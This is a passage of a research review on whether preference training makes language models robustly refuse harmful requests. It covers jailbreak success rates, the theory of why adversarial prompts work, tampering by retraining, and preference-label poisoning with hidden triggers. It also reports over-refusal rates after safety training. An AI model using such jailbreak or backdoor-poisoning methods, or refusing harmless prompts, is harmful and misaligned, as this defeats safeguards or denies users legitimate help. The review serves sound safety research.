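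The evidence is weaker on how much knowledge survives. A judge can label an answer harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. These studies don't compare the accuracy of harmful answers before and after preference training, so they can't rule out that a model keeps the general outline of how to commit a crime but loses some of the details. The most direct evidence from models' internals is about swearing, which requires very little knowledge.

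It's also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. The neuron studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat them on closed models. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that harmful openings can also work on commercial systems, but they don't show which part of its training was responsible. Size may matter, because Kumar and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 and found that standard DPO left the larger models less safe. The advantage of staged training grew from 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 at 8 billion, based on one run at each size.

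Developers can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model by filtering the text it first learns from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that resisted malicious retraining on 300 million tokens about biological threats after safety-focused pretraining. Ordinary refusals can disappear after much less retraining. But according to the review, a model without dangerous knowledge may still find it through online search. Filtering would also do little to prevent the bank letter, because a model can learn most of what it needs to write it from ordinary business correspondence.

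## How well do the refusals hold against adversarial prompts?

Refusals can hold against the adversarial prompts in standard tests, but skilled attackers with time to adapt usually get past them. In one study, a few dollars' worth of extra DPO cut the success rate of attacks missing from the training data by 10 to 30 percentage points. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

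### Why trained refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives the two usual explanations for why adversarial prompts work. The first is that a model's training goals compete. A model learns to write plausible text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with one of the other two goals. InstructGPT had a mild form of this problem, since it became better at writing abusive text on request. The goals also conflict when shallow training lets a model finish a harmful answer it has begun, because stopping would make the text less consistent.

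The second explanation is that refusal training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. A base model learns from trillions of tokens in many languages and formats, while the safety datasets in most DPO studies contain tens of thousands of pairs at most. The model may therefore be able to interpret harmful requests in languages or formats that its refusal training did not cover.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, provide evidence for this. They used SORRY-Bench, which presents its harmful requests plainly and in 20 altered forms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the plain requests, but to 21.4% on average when the same requests were in other languages. They also tested two sizes of Qwen3 that reason before they answer:

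| Form of the request | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Different writing style | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive framing | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Other languages | 24.4% | 10.5% |
| In code | 0.2% | 6.1% |

The larger model was safer on every form of prompt except encoded requests, which the smaller one probably couldn't decode and so didn't need to refuse. The larger model's rate varied a lot between the four codes, so this is only one suggestive case, but it's what one would expect if abilities grow faster than refusals.

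More varied safety data should help with gaps in coverage. It may help less with competing goals, because an assistant still has to follow instructions to be useful.

### Can a suitable prompt always bring the harmful answer back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training can't make a model safe against every prompt if it only makes harmful behaviour rare. They treat the model as a mixture of two components:

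P = a × P(harmful) + (1 − a) × P(well-behaved).

Here a is the harmful component's share before the model receives a prompt. Refusal training reduces a, but probably not to zero, because even the ideal result of DPO or RLHF gives every answer some probability.

A prompt changes the two shares in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If the text is more typical of the harmful component, that component's share grows. Suppose each sentence of a prompt multiplies the odds of the harmful component by exp(D). After n sentences, the odds are

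exp(nD) × a/(1 − a).

If a is one in a million and D is 5, the harmful component takes over within four sentences:

| Sentences in the prompt | Share of the harmful component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the harmful component's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

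(1/D) × [log(1/a) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

The length of the prompt an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of a, so making the harmful component 1,000 times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences when D is 5. Best-of-N sampling adds even less, 0.8 of a sentence when picking the best of 64 answers. Safety instructions at the start of a conversation increase the length needed in proportion to their own length. The model's refusals also increase it, because they count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so an attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt.

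Besides a non-zero probability of harm, the theorem requires a component that stays harmful after every possible prompt. Each further sentence must also distinguish that component from the well-behaved one by at least D on average. A model that complied with one harmful request in a thousand at random would have no such component, because no prompt could make a lapse more likely. The theorem covers only the model, without any outside filter, and a limit on prompt length could block the attack. The prompt in the proof consists of text that the harmful component would write, but a real attacker can't sample from that component directly.

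Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable as a stand-in. They fed its text to the original model, whose answers became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate, although some did not. They got similar results for hostility to immigration. Both behaviours are attitudes, which a model can adopt throughout a conversation. The experiments didn't test help with a crime, which also requires knowledge.

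Wolf and colleagues also found that D was about five times as large for the RLHF model as for its base model. They conjecture that RLHF therefore makes harmful behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If D grows fivefold, a has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10 billion to keep the required prompt the same length. The estimates of D come from the same imperfect stand-ins.

### Extra DPO on adversarial prompts

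Developers can try to close the gaps by including adversarial prompts in the preference pairs. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) did this with two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers of all four models had already used DPO, so the experiment measures the effect of further DPO.

The researchers combined 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 kinds of adversarial prompt into a dataset called Egida. For each model, they took the training prompts it had answered unsafely and used those answers as the rejected ones. The chosen answer was another model's safe reply to the plain version of the request. This kind of pairing gave the worst safety results in *More is Less*, but it still worked here. The researchers didn't test whether the models' own refusals would have worked better.

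Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested the models on topics and attacks that were not used in training. The training topics included violent crime and cybercrime, while the test covered health, illegal weapons and drugs, and non-violent crimes such as fraud. Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. In most cases, the first 2,000 training pairs produced most of the improvement. The largest main runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. Model family mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

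The test attacks were not used in this training, but one of them came from the same published method as two of the training attacks. The test attacks were also templates from earlier research, so the results show that refusals carried over to other known attacks, but not that the refusals would hold against an attacker who studied the retrained model.

The extra training could also cause over-refusal. With nearly 4,000 pairs, the larger Llama refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. With 50,000 pairs, the smaller Llama's refusal rate reached about 35% on a broad set of such prompts and 70% on a harder set, while the larger Qwen's stayed stable. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these rates are approximate. They recommend leaving general preference pairs out of the safety data because every mixture they tried made the models less safe.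 Without those pairs, nearly every chosen answer avoids the request, which may be why some models learned to refuse too much.

### Balancing the two answers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss instead of adding adversarial prompts. For each answer in a pair, they estimate the mutual information between the request and the answer, which is how much the request reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer's tokens. They argue that when this is much higher for one answer than for the other, DPO overfits to particular texts and learns less about the preference between the two answers.

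Balanced DPO multiplies the two implicit rewards by these weights:

weight(chosen) = 2 × I(rejected)^1.5 / [I(chosen)^1.5 + I(rejected)^1.5],

weight(rejected) = 2 − weight(chosen).

If the value of I is twice as high for the refusal as for the harmful answer, the refusal gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful answer gets 1.48. Training then works mainly by making the harmful answer less likely. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in ordinary DPO.

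Both methods used the same 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with harmful requests. The pairs weren't built from the test attacks, so both attacks were new to the training. One is the same kind of added-text attack as in the tests of DOOR. In the other, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The table gives the share of safe answers:

| Model | Training | Plain requests | Added text | Repeated rewriting |
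|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None added | 80.5% | 97.4% | 58% |
| Qwen2-7B | DPO | 84.0% | 93.5% | 76% |
| Qwen2-7B | Balanced DPO | 92.0% | 98.6% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 47.1% | 77.0% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 70.3% | 65.3% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced DPO | 73.5% | 81.8% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | None added | 67.5% | 75.4% | 44% |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 78.9% | 90.5% | 56% |
| Vicuna-7B | Balanced DPO | 85.6% | 90.9% | 58% |

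Ordinary DPO made all three models safer on plain requests and against attacks that repeatedly rewrite the request, but it made Mistral and Qwen2 less safe against attacks that add text to it. A developer who tested Mistral only on plain requests would have missed the decline.

Balanced DPO did better than ordinary DPO in every column, but the evidence that it resists attacks better is weak. The rewriting test used 50 requests, so Balanced DPO led by two requests for Qwen2, four for Mistral and one for Vicuna. The added-text test started from only 25 requests. The improvement on plain requests is more convincing for Qwen2 and Vicuna, at 7 to 8 percentage points.

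### Teaching the model why a request is harmful

Hu and colleagues suspect that refusals fail because models react to surface features of a request without working out why it is harmful. To test this, they switched off the parts of several chat models that were most useful for telling right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 41% to 24%, yet it still gave safe answers to almost all the test prompts. This suggests that refusing a plain request takes little reasoning, but it doesn't show that more reasoning would help models refuse a disguised one.

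Their remedy begins with SFT on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones. GPT-4o added an explanation to each example of why the request is harmful or safe and how the answer follows. This training cut Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate across SORRY-Bench's plain and altered requests from 39.0% to 5.4%, while safety SFT without the explanations cut it to 9.2%.

DPO comes next. The model writes five answers to each of a set of adversarial prompts, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the two together. About 15% of the model's failures had shown a mismatch, such as sound reasoning followed by a harmful answer. Alignment-Weighted DPO therefore calculates a separate DPO loss for each part:

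loss = w × loss(reasoning) + (1 − w) × loss(answer),

where w is the reasoning's share of the difference in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected texts. If the scores differ by 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.7 for the answer, w is 0.125, so the training concentrates on the answer.

On the same pairs, ordinary DPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate to 1.83%, and the weighted version reduced it to 0.81%. About four fifths of that difference came from requests in code, where the rates were 4.3% and 0.1%. On plain requests, both methods had a rate of 1.8%. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came from SFT with explanations followed by ordinary DPO, and the weighting added little except on requests in code.

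The test prompts came from a different collection than the training prompts, but both collections were adversarial and may contain similar tricks. In another test, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, Hu and colleagues altered the prompts to make the model skip its reasoning. The attack success rate rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%, which suggests that the model doesn't need to reason about a request to refuse it. The explanations may have helped mainly by improving the training data.

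### Useless answers and predictable attackers

An attack success rate can be too high because the judge counts useless answers as harmful. Suppose an adversarial prompt gets a model to agree to write the fraudulent bank letter, but the letter is too garbled to fool anyone. A judge that checks only whether the model agreed will count this as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT test in 2024 to avoid this by also grading how specific and convincing the answer is. They also found that prompts that got past a model's refusals often made its answers less competent.

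Judging errors matter most when the true rate is low. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is about 6%. In the Egida study, Llama Guard agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, excluding answers the raters were unsure about. The raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time, so better judging may be hard to get. When Hu and colleagues reworded their judge's instructions, its old and new scores for whole answers had a correlation of only 0.67. A difference of one percentage point between two kinds of DPO is therefore weak evidence, even though the same judge scored both.

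In both studies, the judge that scored the test also helped select the training answers. A model trained this way could learn to write harmful answers that this judge fails to flag, which would make its measured rate of harmful answers too low.

Fixed sets of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Before any safety training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 70% of SORRY-Bench's plain requests, but to only 14% of those with persuasive framing and 0.3% of those in code. These weaker attacks bring down the average rate of harmful answers, even though a real attacker would drop them and keep whatever worked.

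Real attackers also change their prompts in response to refusals. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen2 gave safe answers 97% of the time against added text prepared on another model, but only 58% of the time against repeated rewriting. In a small adaptive test by Hu and colleagues, the average harmfulness score fell from 5.17 to 1.75 after their training, but they compared their model with an ordinary Llama, not one trained by plain DPO. Their training made no difference against one of two further attacks.

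*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a non-profit that studies AI security, reports a much larger fixed test. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four commercial models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. It found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI warns that passing its minimum standard doesn't make a model secure, because the test covers only techniques already public.

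### How long expert testers need

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers attack models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while models without RLHF were about as easy to attack at every size. The hardest to attack were models that generated several answers and gave only the least harmful ones, but often because they were evasive.

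Size and ability poorly predict robustness among recent models. Davies (2025), who leads the UK institute's attack team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that capability benchmark scores explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the progress so far to the work developers put into safeguards.

In May 2024, the institute published tests of four leading chatbots. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, fairly simple attacks produced harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers repeated them five times. An automated judge and human experts graded the answers.

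Jailbreaks now take much longer to find on some systems. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the later one. Davies describes the time needed rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Protection still varies between companies, according to the government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

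These times measure all of a system's safeguards together, including any filters around the model, so the fortyfold increase doesn't show that preference training has become forty times harder to defeat. To find out, testers would have to attack the same model with its filters switched off.

The protection also varies by type of harm. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The 10-minute figure is probably the better estimate for a request such as a fraudulent bank letter.

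The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers report such weaknesses to the developers, who try to fix them. Six hours of expert work would deter many casual users, but once one attacker finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

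## What happens when users can retrain the model or corrupt its feedback?

Someone who can retrain a model can usually remove most of its refusals and keep most of its abilities. In a 2026 test of 21 open-weight models, all of them, including five that researchers had trained to resist tampering, gave detailed harmful answers after the most effective tampering. Corrupted feedback can do similar damage during preference training, because DPO and RLHF train a model towards whichever answers are labelled as better. Most working defences depend on a company keeping control of the training.

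### Why retraining is a different threat

An adversarial prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The attacker has to find wording that gets past the refusals, and the developer can later block that wording. Retraining changes the parameters, which store everything the model learned from preference training. A fraudster who has retrained a model can ask for a fake bank letter in plain words, as often as he likes.

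A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps some control, because it can inspect the customer's examples, choose the training settings, test the retrained copy and filter its output. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't control the model's users, inputs or outputs. The developer also can't recall copies once they have been downloaded.

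### How much further training weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) drew attention to this problem after Meta released its Llama models and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. It reported that fine-tuning on even common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, though less than fine-tuning on malicious data did.

Qi and colleagues later measured the effect on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Before retraining, the models gave harmful answers to 1.5% and 1.8% of the test requests. The table shows the rates after ordinary SFT and after a constrained version they designed to protect refusals.

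| Retraining data | Llama, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Training on harmful examples removed most refusals from both models. Training on harmless data had a large effect only on Llama, and only for two of the three tasks. A developer who wanted Llama to summarise conversations could therefore have released a much less safe model without knowing it.

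Retraining on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of the model's answers more than the rest, which fits the earlier evidence that safety training often affects little beyond the opening. Retraining on ordinary examples may do some of the same damage, because in those examples the assistant nearly always starts by doing what the user asked.

### Can better training settings prevent accidental loss?

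Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the accidental loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions. With the usual settings, the model then gave harmful answers to 16% of a set of plain harmful requests. Smaller training steps and larger batches of examples reduced this to about 5%, and the model followed instructions at least as well.

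They also tried keeping a running average of the parameters during training, so that the model moved away from its starting point more gradually. The table gives rates of harmful answers after training on Dolly. The harder prompts come from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts.

| Model and prompts | Usual settings | Better settings | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
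| Qwen2.5-3B, plain | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3-3B, plain | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, harder | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harder | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3-3B, harder | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

All three models improved a lot on plain requests, but adversarial prompts still often worked. The comparison doesn't report how often adversarial prompts worked on the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining weakness came from fine-tuning.

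Kim and colleagues think refusals depend on a narrow range of parameter values, while general usefulness survives larger changes. When they added random noise to Llama's parameters, refusals disappeared at a noise level that had only begun to reduce the quality of its answers. Large training steps could have the same effect by moving the model out of that range before anyone notices a problem.

Other researchers think some conflict between learning a new task and preserving safety will remain even with good settings. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can improve performance on a task and preserve safety at once. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the parameter changes that help with a new task often oppose those that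 preserve refusals. These results are compatible with the experiments by Kim and colleagues, who greatly reduced the loss of safety but didn't show that it always disappears.

The effect of retraining on safety also depends on the dataset and the model. Llama-2-7B still gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests after training without special precautions on a third harmless dataset, ORCA. *DataShield* (2026) found that training on the Alpaca dataset had no obvious effect on Llama 3's safety but severely damaged Qwen2.5's. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples helped, but some models still ended up much less safe than they began.

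### Protecting the first few tokens

The constrained training in Qi and colleagues' table limits how far retraining can change the opening of an answer. It multiplies the usual training signal for each token by

weight = 2σ(β × log(p₀/p)),

where p₀ is the token's probability in the original model and p is its probability now. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. The researchers set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

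If retraining has made the second token of an answer 100 times as likely as before, the token's weight has fallen to 0.0002 and training on it has practically stopped. After the same increase, the fiftieth token still has a weight of 0.77. The model can therefore learn new material for the body of an answer but can't easily learn a new opening.

The method caused little loss of performance on most tasks, though Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. It was less effective when the harmful examples taught the model to comply only if a request contained a hidden trigger. Llama then gave harmful answers to 10.9% of requests with the trigger, down from 90.9% after ordinary training.

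A fine-tuning service could impose this constraint, or careful training settings, on its customers. Neither protects an open-weight model, because a malicious user can train it with the ordinary loss and any settings they choose.

### Models trained to resist tampering

The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such protection works in *TamperBench*, using 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved retraining, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

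That limit matters because a damaged model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Without the limit, the most harmful settings reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which grades the quality of an answer as well as whether the model complied.

Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 after malicious retraining, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was no better protected.

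Assistant training didn't consistently make models less harmful after tampering either. The chat versions of Qwen3 were usually somewhat less harmful than their base models, but the chat versions of Llama 3 were usually more harmful. The chat and base versions of Llama 3 refused about equally often, and the chat versions seem to have scored higher for harmfulness because they wrote better answers. Training that improves an assistant can therefore make its harmful answers more useful once the refusals are gone.

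Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. One defence, TAR, which simulates tampering during training, reduced the worst score by 0.12. But before tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format. Another defence, CRL, reduced the damage from harmless retraining but made almost no difference against malicious retraining.

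Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. When they tuned a defence called Booster against a much weaker attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score for the base version of Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength attack still raised the score of every defended model in this comparison to at least 0.82. Current defences may stop a half-hearted attempt or an accident, but not someone who keeps trying different settings.

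Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of malicious training in their papers, but outside testers usually need only several hundred steps to defeat even the best defences.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

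The filtered models mentioned earlier resisted retraining on 300 million tokens about biological threats for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after the first stage of training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't restore knowledge of these threats either, though it quickly undid one of the defences added later.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't very many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands. They expect a shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle. The biology texts they used came from a project that reportedly cost more than $200,000, including its tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

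When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it much as the unfiltered model did. Adding a defence that disrupts how the network processes harmful text helped, but nothing they tried withstood retraining combined with information supplied in the prompt. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the results don't directly show how useful the models would be to someone planning an attack.

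Filtering probably works against only some crimes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. When they tested another team's models, trained on text with toxic material removed, the filtering did not consistently protect against retraining. This is another reason filtering would do little to prevent the fraudulent bank letter.

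*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses is hard to filter, but still says filtering training data is safer than relying on current post-training safeguards. Some developers have only begun to filter for particular dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and postpones detection tailored to individual harms until future models.

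Later training can also reduce the benefit. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that fine-tuning image generators on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe images they produced by about 9 percentage points, even when the original training data contained no unsafe images.

### When the feedback is wrong

A person can also corrupt a model without editing its parameters directly, by changing the preference labels. If someone marks the fraudulent letter as better than the refusal, both DPO and RLHF train the model towards the letter. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) lists deliberate falsification as a cause of bad labels, along with inexperience, inattention, bias and unclear context.

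Preference-based fine-tuning can still favour refusal when a fairly large number of labels are bad. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer refusing to writing the letter, and an attacker reverses a quarter of the labels at random. Refusing still wins 69% of the comparisons, but the implicit reward gap that fits those comparisons falls from 2 to 0.8. The attacker would have to reverse more than half of the labels at random to make writing the letter the preferred response.

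With a hidden trigger, an attacker can corrupt the model using far fewer bad labels. If the bad labels appear only on prompts that contain the trigger, the correct labels on other prompts don't contradict them. The model can then learn to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the trigger.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested data poisoning with and without a trigger on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. With a trigger, corrupting 0.5% of the pairs, about 212 of 42,537, was enough to draw harmful answers from models trained with DPO. The paper compares this with earlier work on PPO, where attacks needed at least 4%. Without a trigger, an effective attack on DPO required corrupting about 25% of the pairs.

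This comparison may overstate DPO's vulnerability in practice. The 0.5% figure applies to an attacker who can identify the most influential pairs. When pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed roughly as much corruption as PPO. The effect at 0.5% was also partial. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, Llama 2 averaged 3.4 at that level after the longest training, compared with 4.2 when 4% of the pairs were corrupt. DPO does seem more vulnerable than PPO to a well-informed attacker, because a similar attempt to select pairs hadn't made the earlier attack on PPO more efficient.

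Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that DPO was more vulnerable at a lower β, which amplifies false labels as well as correct ones.

The amount of corrupted feedback needed to manipulate a model varies by attack. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough, while *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which misleading RLHF could require adding many preference pairs. Changing the loss may not help much, because *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that corrupted user feedback had comparable effects on DPO and KTO.

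*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the preference pairs that most influence training, or giving them less weight. This targets the labels an attacker would most want to corrupt, but it could also discard uncorrupted labels about unusual crimes if few other pairs cover the same behaviour.

### Testing after every fine-tune

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) that preference optimisation on harmless-looking data can itself weaken a model's refusals. A fine-tuning service therefore can't rely on screening what customers upload and needs to test the resulting model.

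*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that an average safety score isn't enough to detect harmful retraining. Suppose fraud makes up 5% of the test requests, and fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers about fraud from 1% to 21%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. A service that lets users retrain its model would have to compare the results for each kind of crime before and after training. Even then, it could miss a hidden trigger, because the model would behave normally on every request that doesn't contain the trigger.

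If a test reveals a loss of safety, the service can withhold the model or try to repair it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* presents evidence that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of a model without erasing it. The paper uses this finding to restore refusals while preserving performance on the new task. Refusals may therefore survive retraining, much as harmful abilities survive preference training.

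Before releasing an open-weight model, developers can at least retrain a copy as an attacker would, to find out what others could do with it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight release whose developer had published such a test, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

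## Do safer answers in tests mean less crime in the world?

Safer answers probably prevent some crime, but the evidence doesn't show how much. A refusal prevents a crime only if the offender needed the model's help and couldn't get it some other way. In the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices with risky biology, novices with chatbots completed the main series of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But AI companies' reports describe offenders who got useful help from models that had refused their more obvious requests.

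### From a refusal to a prevented crime

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters ask a model for the bank letter, and preference training cuts the share who get one from 90% to 10%. The model then writes 800 fewer letters. If a tenth of those 800 fraudsters couldn't have written the letter themselves, 80 need another source. If three quarters of the 80 get a letter from another model or an accomplice, 20 go without. If half of those 20 would have defrauded someone with the letter, the training has prevented 10 frauds.

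These shares are invented, and they would differ for another crime. If nearly all offenders needed expert help and few could find it elsewhere, refusals would matter in most cases, although many of the crimes might have failed anyway.

The evidence on whether offenders need AI is mixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who added AI to their existing methods. One was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Such a network would probably carry on without a chatbot, so refusing its requests might reduce the amount of fraud without stopping the fraudsters.

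Other offenders seem to depend on the model much more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that individuals now run campaigns that recently needed many skilled people. This is the company's own assessment, made without a comparison group of similar offenders who didn't use AI. The same report also describes people who used Claude to write weapons software for hardware they already had and understood.

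Many offenders can also turn to another model if one refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so an offender refused by one model may already be using another. They could also use an open-weight model that someone has retrained to comply. Even without another model, a skilled user may get the answer from the same one with an adversarial prompt, as the UK AI Security Institute did with every system it tested.

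All of this concerns harm that a user asks for. A model could also take a harmful action that nobody requested while working on an innocent task. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't directly address that problem, because there is no harmful request to refuse.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether people need a model's help is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

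The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) succeeded. If chatbots give novices no useful help with such work, refusing to help novices can't prevent any harm.

But the chatbot may still have helped. Chatbot users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference could be due to chance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that chatbot users were 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a small disadvantage and a large advantage.

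The trial was also too small for such a difficult project. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

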